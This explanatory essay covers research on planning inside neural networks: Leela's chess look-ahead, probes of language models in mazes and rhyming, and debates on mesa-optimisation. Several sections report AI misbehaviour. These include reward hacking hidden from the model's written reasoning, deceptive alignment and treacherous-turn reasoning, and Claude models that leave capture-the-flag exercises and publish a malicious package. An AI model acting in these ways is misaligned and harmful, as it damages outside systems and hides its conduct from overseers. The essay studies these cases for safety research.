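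To test whether the network represents alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of the *third* move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the *first* move of the other. So the network seems to represent both continuations at once, which is part of what selection requires. The result is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100 per cent. Anything that makes one first move less likely therefore makes the others more likely, even if the network judges each line separately.

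### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

All of this work concentrated on positions that the network gets right. Sandmann and colleagues instead asked what happens inside the network when it gets a position wrong. They took the activations after each layer, skipped the contributions of all the later layers, and passed the result to the component that normally produces the move probabilities. This gives a provisional choice of move after each layer.

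The provisional choices make sense as chess moves. When the researchers entered each layer in a tournament as a separate player, the ratings rose from 609 for the first layer to 1,117 for layer 11, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 13 is the second to last.) However, the network often ranked the right move first in an earlier layer but a wrong one first in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call the puzzles where this happens *forgotten puzzles*.

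In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen with a capture on f1 and force checkmate on the next move. The network retreats the queen to c8 instead.

| Read out after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Input, before any layer** | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| **Layer 0** | 45.7% | under 0.1% |
| **Layer 5** | 66.5% | under 0.1% |
| **Layer 11** | 60.3% | under 0.1% |
| **Layer 12** | 88.3% | under 0.1% |
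| **Layer 13** | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| **Final output** | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The early figures probably don't come from look-ahead. After layer 0, the four possible queen captures together have 98 per cent of the probability, though three of them lose. The change at layer 12, which contains the head L12H12, is better evidence of look-ahead. The winning capture rises to 88.3 per cent, while its main rival, a capture on h2, drops from 23.3 to 3.3 per cent. Two layers later, the most probable move is a retreat that leaves Black losing by the equivalent of nearly five pawns.

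Such cases are common among hard puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it forgot. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent after the correct earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line once someone else had started it. Of the winning lines in the forgotten set, 45.6 per cent end in checkmate and 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice. The filters favour sacrifices, but in an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, sacrifices still appear in 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 26 per cent of the solved ones.

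### Is the look-ahead still working?

The network may fail at these puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down and the right move came up earlier by luck. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the three methods on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, exceeding a threshold based on random squares in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles usable for this test. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

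In the queen puzzle, cutting that weight lowered the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead was therefore still pushing the output of Leela's network towards the right move, but something else outweighed it, and the network chose the wrong one.

It is less clear how often look-ahead was necessary for the right answer in the middle layers. The test covered 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the single weight removed the right move from the top in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent for cutting the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting the equivalent weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimums, since the information may have other routes, but rules of thumb could account for some of the remaining puzzles.

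The network's value output does not show that it is winning either. The average winning chance it gives is 21.6 per cent in forgotten positions, compared with 63.0 per cent in solved ones. Once the right move has been played, the figure for the forgotten positions rises to 75.6 per cent. Part of the computation favours the winning move, but neither output fully reflects this, so it would be misleading to say that the network knows the answer and withholds it.

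### A learned preference for safe play

When the network drops a winning move, it replaces it with a quiet one in 68.3 per cent of cases, which suggests a general tendency to avoid risk. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written formulas in an old version of Stockfish, which score features of a position such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

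They then tried to reverse this tendency. They used positions from ordinary computer games to calculate which change to the activations after layer 13 would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. The share of the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles that the network solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the filtered set of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

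This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the intervention does more than uncover answers that were already there, because with it the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles it had not solved at *any* layer. Part of the gain may come from making attacking moves more likely in general, since the answer to a puzzle is so often an attack. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures were just stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices. They found a moderate connection, but three of the four measures worked clearly better than that connection would predict. They have not identified the mechanism that produces the caution, but 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last step of the last layer, which means that much of the change happens in that step.

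Removing that last layer would be a poor fix, because the full network is rated about 600 points higher than layer 13. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes, but puzzles collect the positions where a sacrifice works.

The training target was not the cause either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. Positions like these probably never came up in training, and the network applied a habit that works well elsewhere. Other Leela networks of different sizes also forget puzzles, though Sandmann and colleagues ran their interventions on only one network.

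Finding a planner inside a network may therefore not be enough to tell us what the network will do. Dovetail's claim that a system with agent-like structure will behave like an agent in general fails here, but for a different reason than in the satnav example, where the map was wrong. Leela's network represents these positions accurately enough to find the winning line, and its look-ahead works, but the look-ahead is only one influence on the move. To predict the move, a researcher would also have to know how strong the other influences are in that position.

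### What the outside search corrects

With enough time, Leela's outside search finds most of the moves that its network drops. In the queen puzzle, the network's final probability for the retreat to c8 is 6.4 times that for the capture on f1. If all the losing moves look equally bad and the search gives untried moves the same value, then under the scoring rule it visits the retreat about six times before it first tries the capture. The capture leads to a position where the network's value output gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning, so further visits go to the capture. If the search had started from the probabilities at layer 12, it would have tried the capture first.

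Sandmann and colleagues confirmed the general pattern by running the engine with different amounts of search. It needed more search on forgotten puzzles when it used the final layer's probabilities than when it used those from layer 13, although the final layer helped on solved puzzles. They point out that a model without an outside search has nothing to make this correction, so a similar conflict inside it would directly affect its behaviour.

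## What is inside a language model that acts like an agent?

Leela does part of its planning in a network and part in a separate program that runs the network. AI agents built on language models have the same division, but they can also plan in the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. When such an agent tracks down a bug in a large piece of software, the planning could be happening in any of these three places.

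### Weights, written reasoning and the loop

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with more code, called the *runtime*. The runtime sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use one of the tools. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies.

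Suppose you ask a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The goal is in the text you typed, and what the model has learned about software is in its weights. The model may also write out a plan, which can guide the rest of the work because each new token depends on the text so far. If the runtime samples ten different fixes from the model, tests them all and keeps the best, that is selection in Demski's sense. If it sends the error messages back to the model after each attempt until the tests pass, that is control. An engineer can find either process by reading the runtime's code, without looking inside the network.

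*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between model and runtime after Descartes' division of mind from body. The runtime usually holds the rules for memory, permissions, retrying and stopping, and these reach the model only if the runtime includes them in its input text. Animals have no such boundary. Their ability to predict evolved as part of the feedback loops that control movement, whereas developers first train a language model to predict text and only afterwards use it for control.

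The paper treats the boundary between the model and its runtime as a design choice with advantages and drawbacks. Engineers can log every request that crosses it and block the ones they don't want. But small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of the stored memory can change what the agent does. Badly connected tools may also make a model seem less capable than it is until someone makes a minor repair to the runtime. A safety test of a model in one runtime is therefore weak evidence about the same model in another.

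*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) takes the stricter position that a system is a genuine agent only if its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning are inside it. It calls systems that depend on engineered workflows "agentic" and reserves "agentive" for systems whose abilities come from within. A coding agent that gets its goal and stopping rule from outside would be agentic but not agentive.

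The requirement about goals is hard to combine with Wentworth's account of search, which allows the goal to come from outside. A satnav gets its destination from the driver but still finds the route, so an outside goal doesn't show that the planning happens outside too. Which boundary to draw depends on what you want to predict. You have to consider the model and the runtime together to predict what a deployed agent will do, but you need to know what is in the weights to predict what the model would do with different tools or with no runtime limiting it.

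### A language model in a maze

The behavioural part of the study by Arghal and colleagues shows how work can be split between a model and its runtime. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate square grids to a goal. The prompt contains the rules, the goal and a text picture of the current grid. The model writes brief reasoning and chooses up, down, left or right, and the runtime then makes the move.

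The runtime keeps track of the model's position, and the prompt doesn't include earlier moves, so the model has no record of where it has just been. This makes it easy for the model to get stuck moving back and forth between squares. Arghal and colleagues ended each run after one and a half times the length of the shortest route, partly because this sometimes happened.

The model was tested ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7×7 to 15×15. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. The figure also fell from 100 per cent on grids without obstacles to 66.6 per cent in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right.

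In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It did so in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, because it included a long explanation of how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door.

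A third layout had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key. This is weaker evidence of attraction to the key, since the study doesn't report how often the model took that route without the key there.

The model did much worse when it could see only the squares within three steps and those it had already uncovered. It still walked into walls and returned to known dead ends, even though the researchers gave it a full history of its moves. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a leading model at the time, avoided the walls but also returned to dead ends. Both models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. They hardly used the memory that the runtime supplied, whereas the 1979 maze robots that mapped their junctions could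 learn from a wrong turn.

### A map in the activations

Some of the model's wrong moves might be sensible given how it represents the grid. To find out, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. The probe took the coordinates of a square and predicted what was there. They repeated this for every square to decode a complete map.

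The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually found the goal and the model's position, but it also marked several neighbouring squares for each. Its single best guess for each was on average less than two squares from the correct one, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. A simpler, linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got 39.1 per cent of squares right on 11×11 grids, compared with 75.7 per cent for the main probe. The main probe may therefore be building part of the map itself from information scattered across the activations.

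A map of the current grid is also only part of a world model. To plan with the map, the model has to represent that moving right changes its column by one and that walls block movement. The probe doesn't test whether it represents either fact.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the moves the model made.

| Grid size | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that are right on the decoded map |
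|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| **Average** | **86.9%** | **82.5%** | **57.9%** |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This analysis would usefully supplement purely behavioural measures, which can't easily distinguish a system with a poor map from one that isn't pursuing the goal.

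However, some wrong moves would match any inaccurate map by chance. In an open area, two of the four moves are correct whenever the goal is in a different row and a different column, and the study does not report how many matches to expect by chance. The share of matches was lowest, at 37.4 per cent, in the mazes without loops, where the route depends on the walls that the probe reads badly.

The true grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61.1 and 86.6 per cent were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. The researchers' explanation is that a single decoded position hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid. But every extra candidate gives a move another chance to count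 as right. The map also comes from before the reasoning, and the model can use the grid in the prompt again while it reasons, so it may no longer be relying on the map when it moves.

### Is there a plan, and does the model use it?

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next moves from its activations. The decoder had to predict all the moves at once, so it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time with activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent with activations from after. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3 per cent of the time, with activations from before the reasoning.

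Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the activations contain some information about the later moves. But the moves in a route aren't independent, so a decoder could also beat random guessing by learning that routes often continue in a straight line. The evidence fits the idea that the activations represent a rough direction at least as well as the idea that they store a route like the ones in the Sokoban network.

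By the end of its reasoning, the model usually gives one action a probability close to 1, but the decoder still gets a single move wrong a third of the time. This may be partly because the choice is already in the text. If the model has just written that it should go left, later layers can attend to the word "left", so the activations at the end of the reasoning don't need to hold a separate copy. Reasoning also made the map harder to decode, lowering the probe's accuracy from 75 to 60 per cent.

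To test whether any of this information affects the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and had no best moves in common, then copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on the other. They patched three layers one at a time, at the whole grid, only the changed squares, the end of the prompt or the end of the reasoning. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move. Patching all the layers at once changed it, but only at the grid or at the token just before the answer.

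The successful patches reveal little about the map. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing activations just before the answer is almost the same as replacing the answer. The unsuccessful patches don't show that the map is unused, because a model can often recover information lost in one place from another token or layer. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread across layers and describe the causal link as an open challenge. The evidence is weaker than for Leela, where patching a single square in one layer affected the choice of move.

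### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The causal evidence of planning is better in a much smaller task, writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. A model could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme when it got to the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and then write a line that ends with it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They broke its activations into *features*, components that ideally each stand for one concept. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed this feature and activated one for another word, the model wrote a different line that led up to the new word. The feature therefore influenced both the rhyme and the words before it.

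Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned these two effects into a definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In *forward planning*, something inside the model represents a later word and causes the model to write it. In *backward planning*, it also causes the model to write something that prepares for that word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have an active feature for Austin, which causes it to write "Austin" after "is". But it would have written "is" without knowing the capital, so this is forward planning without backward planning. The definition excludes cases in which a probe can predict a later word but the model isn't planning for it.

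The test used models from the Qwen-3 family and sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common word, and only the model with 14 billion weights got most of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for "accountant" made the models that had succeeded less likely to write "an". Boosting the same features by a factor of five helped models that had failed. This planning spans only two words, but it satisfies both parts of the definition.

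The couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyming sound and boosted those for another. The largest model then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for its ordinary rhymes. To test whether the rest of the line had also changed to suit the new rhyme, they removed the last word and asked the model to complete the line with that rhyme. It did no better with the altered line than with the original, so the rest of the altered line was no better suited to the new rhyme.

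The Qwen models seem to leave the rhyme until near the end of the second line, when some features detect that the line is about to finish. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyming sound forward. This heuristic usually works, and it doesn't require the model to represent a rhyming word at the start. The largest model did sometimes prepare for a short phrase, for example by activating a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night".

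In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. They examined more than ten models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe on the next word. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In all the other models it had almost no effect, although changing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well.

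Most of the models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it. Ma and Rui suggest that attention to the rhyming word may copy the information to the line break without anything later depending on the copy. But in Gemma, five attention heads carry information about the rhyme to the line break, and the model relies on it there from about the thirtieth layer. The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an error range of 48 to 78 per cent. The experiment also doesn't test whether Gemma prepares the rest of its line to fit the rhyme, so it doesn't establish backward planning.

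*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that in many models, adding numbers to the activations can change a planned rhyme or the answer to a question. Whether a model counts as planning depends a good deal on which of these tests it must pass.

None of the couplet studies shows a model comparing several possible rhymes and choosing the best, which selection would require. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing this question. They compressed models' activations into short codes and found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that the codes kept information about correct continuations the model didn't use. But a model can represent two options without comparing them, as with the two lines of play in Leela.

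Hanna and Ameisen suggest why language models might be slow to learn planning. When a model trains on existing text and fails to predict "an", it still makes its next prediction from text that contains the correct "an". A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training may favour planning more strongly. Developers now train their leading models in both ways, and these models are far more capable than Qwen-3 14B. Qwen's failure to plan a line of verse is therefore poor evidence about what current models can do.

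### Does the written reasoning show the plan?

A model's written reasoning can contain a plan that anyone can read. A transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive steps of computation before each token, so for a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If those results appear in the text because the model needs them, the text is good evidence of how it reached its answer.

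On an easier problem, the model can reach the answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. *What's the plan?* cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers and the models wrote explanations justifying those answers. The paper treats this as a sign of planning, because a model can only rationalise an answer it has already reached. In such cases the plan is in the activations, and the written reasoning misrepresents it.

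Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the engineers didn't intend, for example by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

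In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning it in the first run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the first run to explain why Google doesn't penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning.

The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end of the run, so anyone reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. The larger change was that reasoning with no mention of a hack became weaker evidence that a solution was honest. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions are hacks throughout the run and that the model never mentions hacking in an honest one. At the start, about 11 of the 911 solutions without a mention would be hacks, or 1.2 per cent. By the end, about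 36 of 936 would be, or 3.9 per cent.

A model may also be able to control what it writes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. This ability removes one reason for trusting the text, though it isn't evidence that a model hides anything.

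More capable models may also rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, models will do more of their planning in their activations and less in text that people can read.

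### How much can researchers read from the activations?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a network works, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. Taufeeque and colleagues achieved roughly this for much of the Sokoban network. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand its models' misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. Another is the concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less than they used to. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

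The newer tools translate a model's activations into words. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes to a middle layer's activations would affect what the model later writes, and averages these estimates over many positions in text. Researchers use the result to list the concepts active at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activations into clusters and mostly discarding those that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version was better at finding intermediate reasoning steps that a model used but didn't write down.

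Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of the monitors it runs on its models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted.

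An engineer could use a list of active concepts as a warning that an agent was about to hide something, whether or not the agent had compared alternatives first. The list would be much less useful for finding out whether the agent contains a search process or an explicit objective. For example, "rabbit" would appear on the list if a model was planning to end a line with that rhyme, but also if it had merely associated rabbits with carrots. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would still have to change the activations and see whether the rest of the line changed.

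## Is a system that searches more dangerous than one that only steers?

Finding a search process inside a network takes a lot of work, and safety researchers have most reason to do it if search makes a system more dangerous. In 2019 many of them assumed it did. Others have since argued that a system can do just as much harm by steering, or by learning as it goes.

### Why planners looked like the main worry

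Hubinger and colleagues based their argument on how an optimiser picks its actions. Once training is over, the objective that the engineers wrote plays no further part. The system works out each action from its own objective, so if that is the wrong one, it will pursue the wrong thing with all its skill, like the maze agent that heads for red objects. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them brains that plan for other things, and some people use those brains to decide against having children. (They warn that the analogy won't survive close scrutiny.)

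They call the task of making a trained system's objective match the one the engineers wrote *inner alignment*. Its worst failure would be *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable system with the wrong objective behaves as if it had the right one. Demski wrote about a similar danger, *treacherous turns*, in which a system cooperates until it can get away with not cooperating.

To see why this might take planning, suppose a system scores a point, by its own standard, each time it does something its developers would want to stop. It has ten training episodes left, followed by 1,000 jobs with nobody watching. It gets at most 10 points if it acts on its objective straight away, because training then changes that objective, but 1,000 if it waits. A planner can compare these totals and decide to wait, even if nobody has ever caught it misbehaving. A system that only reacts to its latest feedback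 can't make the comparison. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski thought explicit planners were more likely to turn on people in this reasoned way, but added that nobody understood such systems well enough to be confident.

Dovetail makes a more general argument, that a system's structure determines what it does on untested inputs. *Behavior versus structure* concludes from this that agent structure is what makes a system dangerous. But a wall follower's structure also determines where it will go in every maze. The argument is a good reason to look inside AI systems, but not to look for search in particular.

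Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in a footnote. They were ultimately worried about a system optimising for "some coherent but unsafe objective", and they assumed that a system that searches would have a coherent objective. They thought this was reasonable, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. Leela's network can look ahead to a winning move and then play a different one, which is some evidence that search isn't sufficient.

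### Harm without a plan

Demski also thought that a controller with no search inside it could be severely misaligned. Suppose a program controls a dam's gates. Its engineers want it to keep the water level steady, but it has learned to keep a gauge reading steady, which always matched the water level in training. If the gauge jams at a high reading, the program will hold the gates open and flood the town below, without comparing any options.

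Behaviour can also look deceptive without involving a plan. If you tell a cat off whenever you see it on the kitchen table, it may learn to stay off the table only while you are in the room. Training can teach a network a similar habit by penalising an action only when a monitor notices it. Google's accidental experiment may be an example, since the penalty on the model's written reasoning could have taught it, without any planning, to stop mentioning its hacks.

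A learned habit of this kind should be most reliable in situations like the ones that produced it. A planner could hide something the first time it had a reason to, so testers would have less chance of seeing a milder version first. The two therefore differ in how much warning people get, but not necessarily in how much damage follows.

### Systems that go on learning

In August 2020 Demski returned to the subject and divided the trained systems that might be dangerous into three kinds. A *mesa-searcher* searches, a *mesa-controller* steers without searching, and a *mesa-learner* keeps learning after training ends and its weights stop changing.

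He was responding to experiments in which researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on many bandit problems, each with new slot machines. They then froze the weights and gave the network more problems. It tried the machines for a while and settled on the one that paid best. Suppose one machine pays out on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent. A player who chooses at random wins half the time, while one who has found the better machine wins 80 per cent of the time. A network that improves like this with frozen weights must be storing what it has learned about the machines in its activations.

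Demski found an inner learner more worrying than a thermostat-like set of rules, because a learner can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour nobody has seen before. It might also build a model of its surroundings, even if the training method used none. That model could in principle include the people in charge and the training process, and the system could then manipulate them. Researchers had mostly feared such manipulation from mesa-searchers.

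Demski suggested two reasons why training might build a second learner inside the first. If rewards are rare, an inner learner could give itself more frequent rewards and so learn faster, though these would be a new objective that no engineer had written. The outer training might also adjust too slowly. A commenter added a simpler reason. Training can respond to an action only after the system has taken it, so the system has to find out for itself anything it needs to know during a game.

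### Rain and sun

Demski used the weather to show how gradually prediction can turn into learning. If rainy days always come in pairs, a network trained on this weather will predict more rain after the first wet day, and few people would call that learning. If instead rain makes rain more likely the next day and sun makes sun more likely, a single wet day might raise the network's forecast of rain from 20 to 80 per cent, which looks a little like learning from one example. If rain becomes more likely with each consecutive wet day, the network's forecasts of rain keep improving during a wet spell, although its weights never change.

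In the last stage, the rules change from month to month. Suppose that in some months the weather persists, so tomorrow matches today 90 per cent of the time, and in others it alternates, so they match only 10 per cent of the time. Both kinds of month are equally common, and the network has to infer the current kind from recent days. Rain on the first day gives no evidence either way. A second wet day is nine times as likely in a persistent month as in an alternating one, so the probability of a persistent month rises to 90 per cent. The probability of rain on the third day is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

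| Weather so far | Probability of a persistent month | Forecast of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 50% | 50% |
| **Rain, rain** | 90% | 82% |
| **Rain, rain, rain** | 99% | 89% |

One fixed formula produces all these forecasts, yet people would naturally describe the network as learning what kind of month it is.

The same network would do worse in a month that kept repeating the pattern rain, rain, sun. It can only classify a month as persistent or alternating. Alternating fits better, so it would treat the month as alternating and get one day in three wrong. A network that counted what usually came after each pair of days would soon get every day right. But it would still make mistakes on the pattern rain, rain, rain, sun, because either rain or sun can follow two wet days. Each improvement makes the network more like a general-purpose learner, and there is no obvious step at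 which it becomes one.

Demski nevertheless wanted to reserve the word "mesa-learner" for systems that have a general method of learning, not those that merely have a very good predictive model. His difficult case was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. It did better at arithmetic if the prompt included a few worked sums. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 had probably already picked up arithmetic in training and used the sums only to identify the task. This is *task location*, and the weather network does the same when it chooses between its two kinds of month.

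GPT-3's parodies of Harry Potter are harder to classify as locating a task or learning one. GPT-3 could write them after a very short demonstration, drawing on a great deal it already knew, but the particular task was new. Demski was sure that GPT-3, with its weights frozen, couldn't have learned to write them in an alien language. He leaned towards thinking that locating a task and learning one were meaningfully different, but he had no idea which the bandit networks were doing.

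GPT-3 also had no memory between tokens, so at each token it had to reconstruct anything it had "learned" from the text so far. One participant in the discussion thought the practical difference was that a recurrent network controls its own memory, whereas GPT-3 didn't control the text it was given. That difference has since shrunk, because agents that write out their reasoning produce much of the text they later read.

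### A difference of degree

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagreed with the premise of much of this discussion. He said it had never been clear to him why mesa-optimisation should be tied to search or to a general learning algorithm. He cared about systems whose abilities carry over to new situations while their objectives don't, and he saw no need to treat mesa-optimisers as a separate topic.

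Shah was also unimpressed by the bandit experiments. The best strategy for an unfamiliar set of slot machines is to keep track of what each one has paid, so a network trained to do the task well will do that. He compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and takes account of where the ball is. He therefore didn't think good play was evidence that the weights contained a search algorithm. And if "learning" just meant adapting to observations, he couldn't see how an intelligent system could fail to do it. He thought a good predictive model and a general learner differed only in degree.

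Demski accepted most of this, but it made him more worried. He had thought inner alignment failures were freak events. If systems lie along a continuous range and keep moving up it, such failures are to be expected.

Others defended the distinction. One commenter pointed to a similar OpenAI experiment in which a network found its way out of mazes, and doubted that it could do so quickly and reliably without something you could reasonably call search. Another argued that the difference between locating and learning matters when a safety case depends on a system being unable to do something, because a system that learns may acquire the ability after testing. This commenter conceded that a system limited to locating tasks might not be much safer, since people could easily misjudge what it already knew, and suggested that parts that only steer might together do nearly everything a search does.

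The last suggestion weakens the case for treating search as a separate danger, but leaves as much reason to worry about what search can do. If enough steering produces behaviour like that of search, a test that finds no search isn't very reassuring.

Shah then asked whether Demski now also expected alignment problems to show up in real systems well before those systems could take over the world. Demski had already called this the good news, because it would give people time to work on countermeasures. Shah suspected that more pessimistic researchers would agree that problems would show up early, but might doubt that people would understand the causes, or that they would fix them instead of just patching the symptoms.

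### Reckless, with nothing hidden

Six years later, there are real cases to test this on. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve secret text from a target machine. Each was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

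In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public site for Python software. It decided to upload malicious code under that name. It needed an account to do this, and an email address to open the account. To get the email address, it tried to get a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It settled on the plan at around its 70th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

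The model was clearly planning, at least in its written reasoning. But Anthropic found no sign that it had any goal beyond the exercise, and no attempt to conceal what it had done. It found the same for the models in the other incidents. Anthropic instead describes the faults as recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had said this of only 1 per cent. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the internet was real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent, as it had before.

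Two mechanisms could produce this. The model might be a planner whose objective gives little weight to strangers' computers, so learning that they are real changes nothing. Or it might have a strong tendency to carry on with whatever it is doing and to write reasons that fit. Another experiment supports the second explanation. When the researchers inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone just before a harmful action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 40 per cent when they inserted it three turns earlier. A planner that had accepted the reminder as a constraint shouldn't lose it within three turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found it in the other two incidents it studied closely.

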